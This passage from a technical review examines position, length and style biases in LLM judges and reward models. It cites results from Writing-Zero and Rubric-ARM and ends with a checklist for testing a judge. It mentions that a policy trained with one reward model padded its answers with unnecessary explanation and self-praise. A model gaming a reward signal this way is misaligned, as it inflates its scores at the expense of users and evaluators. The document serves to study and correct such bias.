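| Always picks the first slot | 0.5 | 0 |
| Picks at random each time | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always picks the longer answer, which is better half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If each answer appears equally often in each slot, guessing by position, by style or at random earns the same ordinary reward. Rewarding a model only when it is correct in both orders makes position the worst basis for a guess. But any rule that ignores order, including one based on length or confidence, then earns more than random guessing. Such training could therefore replace a position bias with a style bias on difficult pairs. This follows from the arithmetic, and testing it would require measuring style preferences before and after the training.

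In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge Chinese creative writing by listing its criteria, writing a critique and scoring both answers. They started with example critiques from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which favoured the first answer about 60% of the time. They kept only the 500 of 1,000 pairs that Claude had judged correctly in both orders and fine-tuned Qwen3-32B-Base on both orders of each pair, but the resulting judge favoured the second answer.

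Reinforcement learning on each pair in both orders then moved the share of verdicts for the first slot towards 50%. The share still varied considerably between batches. Jia and colleagues made it more stable by giving more weight to correct verdicts for whichever slot the judge had chosen less often. If the first slot wins 60 of 100 verdicts in a batch, a correct verdict for the first slot gets a weight of 0.8 and a correct verdict for the second gets 1.2.

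A judge can pick the first slot 50% of the time and still change its verdicts when the order is swapped, as the earlier example of Judge Y showed. The trained judge was right on 57.5% of pairs in one of the team's writing tests and 54.8% in the other. A perfectly consistent judge could score 57.5%, but so could one that is consistently right on 15% of pairs and follows order on the rest, as long as it favours each slot equally often. The main results don't include position consistency, which would distinguish these cases.

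Removing position bias is also not enough to produce good rewards. Jia and colleagues compared their pairwise judge with an ordinary reward model, which has no position bias. The reward model was trained on much more data and was more accurate on the same tests, at 64.7% and 62.8%. But the policy trained with it wrote answers with an average length of 1,872, including 417 of unnecessary explanation or self-praise, compared with 1,292 and 58 for the policy trained with the pairwise judge. The two runs also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the reward may not account for the whole difference.

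Xu, Liu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, one to write a rubric for each prompt and the other to judge answers by it. Their system, Rubric-ARM, alternates between training the judge and the rubric writer, and rewards both when the judge's verdict matches the preference label. They shuffled the order of the answers during the judge's training, then tested several judges with the answers in the dataset's original order, in reverse order, and in a random mixture of the two. PPE-IFEval tests whether a judge can identify the answer that follows the instructions. The last column is the gap between a judge's best and worst accuracy across the three orderings, averaged over six tests.

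| Judge | PPE-IFEval, original order | PPE-IFEval, reverse order | Average gap, six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6% | 75.8% | 22.1 points |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek version) | 52.8% | 54.7% | 6.2 points |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen version) | 54.8% | 50.4% | 4.6 points |
| Rubric-RM | 70.8% | 67.2% | 2.5 points |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.8% | 71.0% | 1.3 points |

RRM-7B's accuracy depends almost entirely on the order of the answers. When the orders are randomly mixed, it scores 51.0%, about the same as guessing. If it always picked a winner, the 46-point gap between the two orders means that it changed its choice on at least 46% of pairs when the order changed. A developer who tested only one order could have concluded that it was a fairly good judge or much worse than chance, depending on the order used.

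Rubric-ARM is far more stable, but the comparison doesn't show why. Xu, Liu and colleagues credit the shuffling, but they didn't test a version trained in a fixed order. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the difference, because RRM-7B and both versions of RM-R1 were also trained with it. Rubric-RM, an earlier system with rubrics but no reinforcement learning, is more stable than all three. The rubrics, the underlying model and the training data could each have contributed. Also, if the better answer comes first in some pairs and second in others, the gains and losses in accuracy cancel, so the accuracy gap understates order effects.

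Even with this judge, the researchers collected verdicts in both orders when they trained policies. For DPO, they kept only pairs on which the two verdicts agreed. For reinforcement learning, they averaged the verdicts.

Training can also target style and stated confidence, as retraining on rewritten pairs, PPO-M and PPO-C do. Zhou, Huang and colleagues extend the approach to LLM judges by creating losing answers with irrelevant features, such as an assertive tone. They report that training on the resulting pairs reduces bias and largely preserves general judging ability. But like the retraining by Bharadwaj and colleagues, this method can make a judge penalise features that readers like.

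### Telling the judge what to ignore

An instruction to ignore order or length adds almost nothing to the cost of running a judge, but it depends on the model's ability to follow it, whereas a change to attention such as PINE removes the order effect by construction. The standard MT-Bench prompt already told judges not to let order or length influence them, and GPT-4's position consistency with that prompt was 65%. Zheng and colleagues raised it to 77.5% by adding a few worked examples, which made the prompt longer and more expensive. They did not report results without the instruction, so it may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't solve the problem.

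Warnings about style have had mixed results, as in EMBER. Instructions can also have side effects. When Zhao, Wang and Chen told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to put correctness first, it returned more ties.

Telling a judge what to check may work better. Xu, Liu and colleagues gave a commercial model a rubric for each prompt, written by another model, and its average accuracy over ten tests rose from 64.9% to 71.3%. The gain was largest on a test of precise instructions, from 13.2% to 42.5%, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 89.6% to 79.6%. In one of their examples, a user asked whether a thumb war is violent. A judge without a rubric chose a detailed answer about armed conflict. Rubric-ARM's rubric required an answer about thumb wars, and its judge chose correctly. In this case the rubric kept irrelevant detail from deciding the verdict, but the researchers did not measure whether rubrics in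 a prompt generally reduce length or position bias.

Asking the model to reason before its verdict might also help. When Zhou, Huang and colleagues moved the better answer from first to second place, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 8–10% of their correct verdicts, while Kimi-K2-Instruct reversed 25.4%. The researchers attribute the lower rates to stronger reasoning, but the models differ in many other ways. In EMBER, asking for reasoning helped when models compared pairs of answers but not when they judged single answers.

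### Testing a judge before using it

A judge's published accuracy or bias may not hold for a new prompt or task, so the test should use the same prompt and task as the real annotation. About 200 pairs are enough to find large problems.

1. **Swap the answers, and repeat some judgments without swapping.** Judge every pair twice in one order and once in the other. Count how often the verdict changes between identical prompts and how often it changes after the swap. If the rates are 18% and 20%, most of the instability is noise. If they are 2% and 20%, most of it comes from order. Count ties and wins for each slot separately as well. With 200 pairs, a flip rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 6 points. Accuracy in a single order can hide the problem: Qwen3-8B was right on 86.4% of pairs in the test by Zhou, Huang and colleagues when the better answer came first, but on only about 47% in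 both orders.

2. **Compare the judge with people, using Cohen's kappa.** Have at least two people label the same pairs independently, with the same options as the judge. Calculate kappa between the judge and each person, and between the people. The second value shows how much agreement is realistic. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two trained annotators gave the same label to 66.5% of 400 pairs, a kappa of 0.48. A judge with a kappa of 0.45 against such annotators would be nearly as good a substitute for one of them as the other. If kappa is low even between the people, clearer instructions may help more than a different judge.

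3. **Change only the length.** Take an answer and write a longer version that adds no information. Show the judge both versions in both orders, and ask people to choose between them too. A judge that picks the padded version much more often than people do has a length bias. Human choices matter here because a longer version may be easier to read even without new information.

4. **Change only a weakener.** Add "I'm not sure, but" to an answer and leave the rest alone. Avoid phrases such as "it seems unlikely that", which change the claim. Use both correct and incorrect answers, and record which are which. The weakener should make no difference to a judge that only checks correctness against a reference answer. A judge of usefulness that knows which answers are correct should prefer the plain version only for those.

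5. **Try a judge from another model family.** This matters most when the judge's own family is among the systems under comparison. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, 18.5% of pairwise outcomes changed when a panel contained a judge related to one of the candidates, compared with a panel balanced across families. If the winner depends on the choice of judge, human labels for the disputed pairs are a better use of money than more verdicts from either judge.

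The right correction depends on the test results. If a judge's verdicts change when the answers are swapped but not when the same comparison is repeated, it should see each pair in both orders, or in a random order if only the average matters. If it also over-rewards length, a regression can correct a leaderboard, but training labels need a judge without that preference or human labels for the affected pairs. A penalty for hedging is harder to remove afterwards, because the right adjustment depends on whether the doubt was justified. Giving the judge a reference answer or criteria for when to express doubt addresses the cause more directly. The judge needs to be tested again whenever the model, prompt or task changes.
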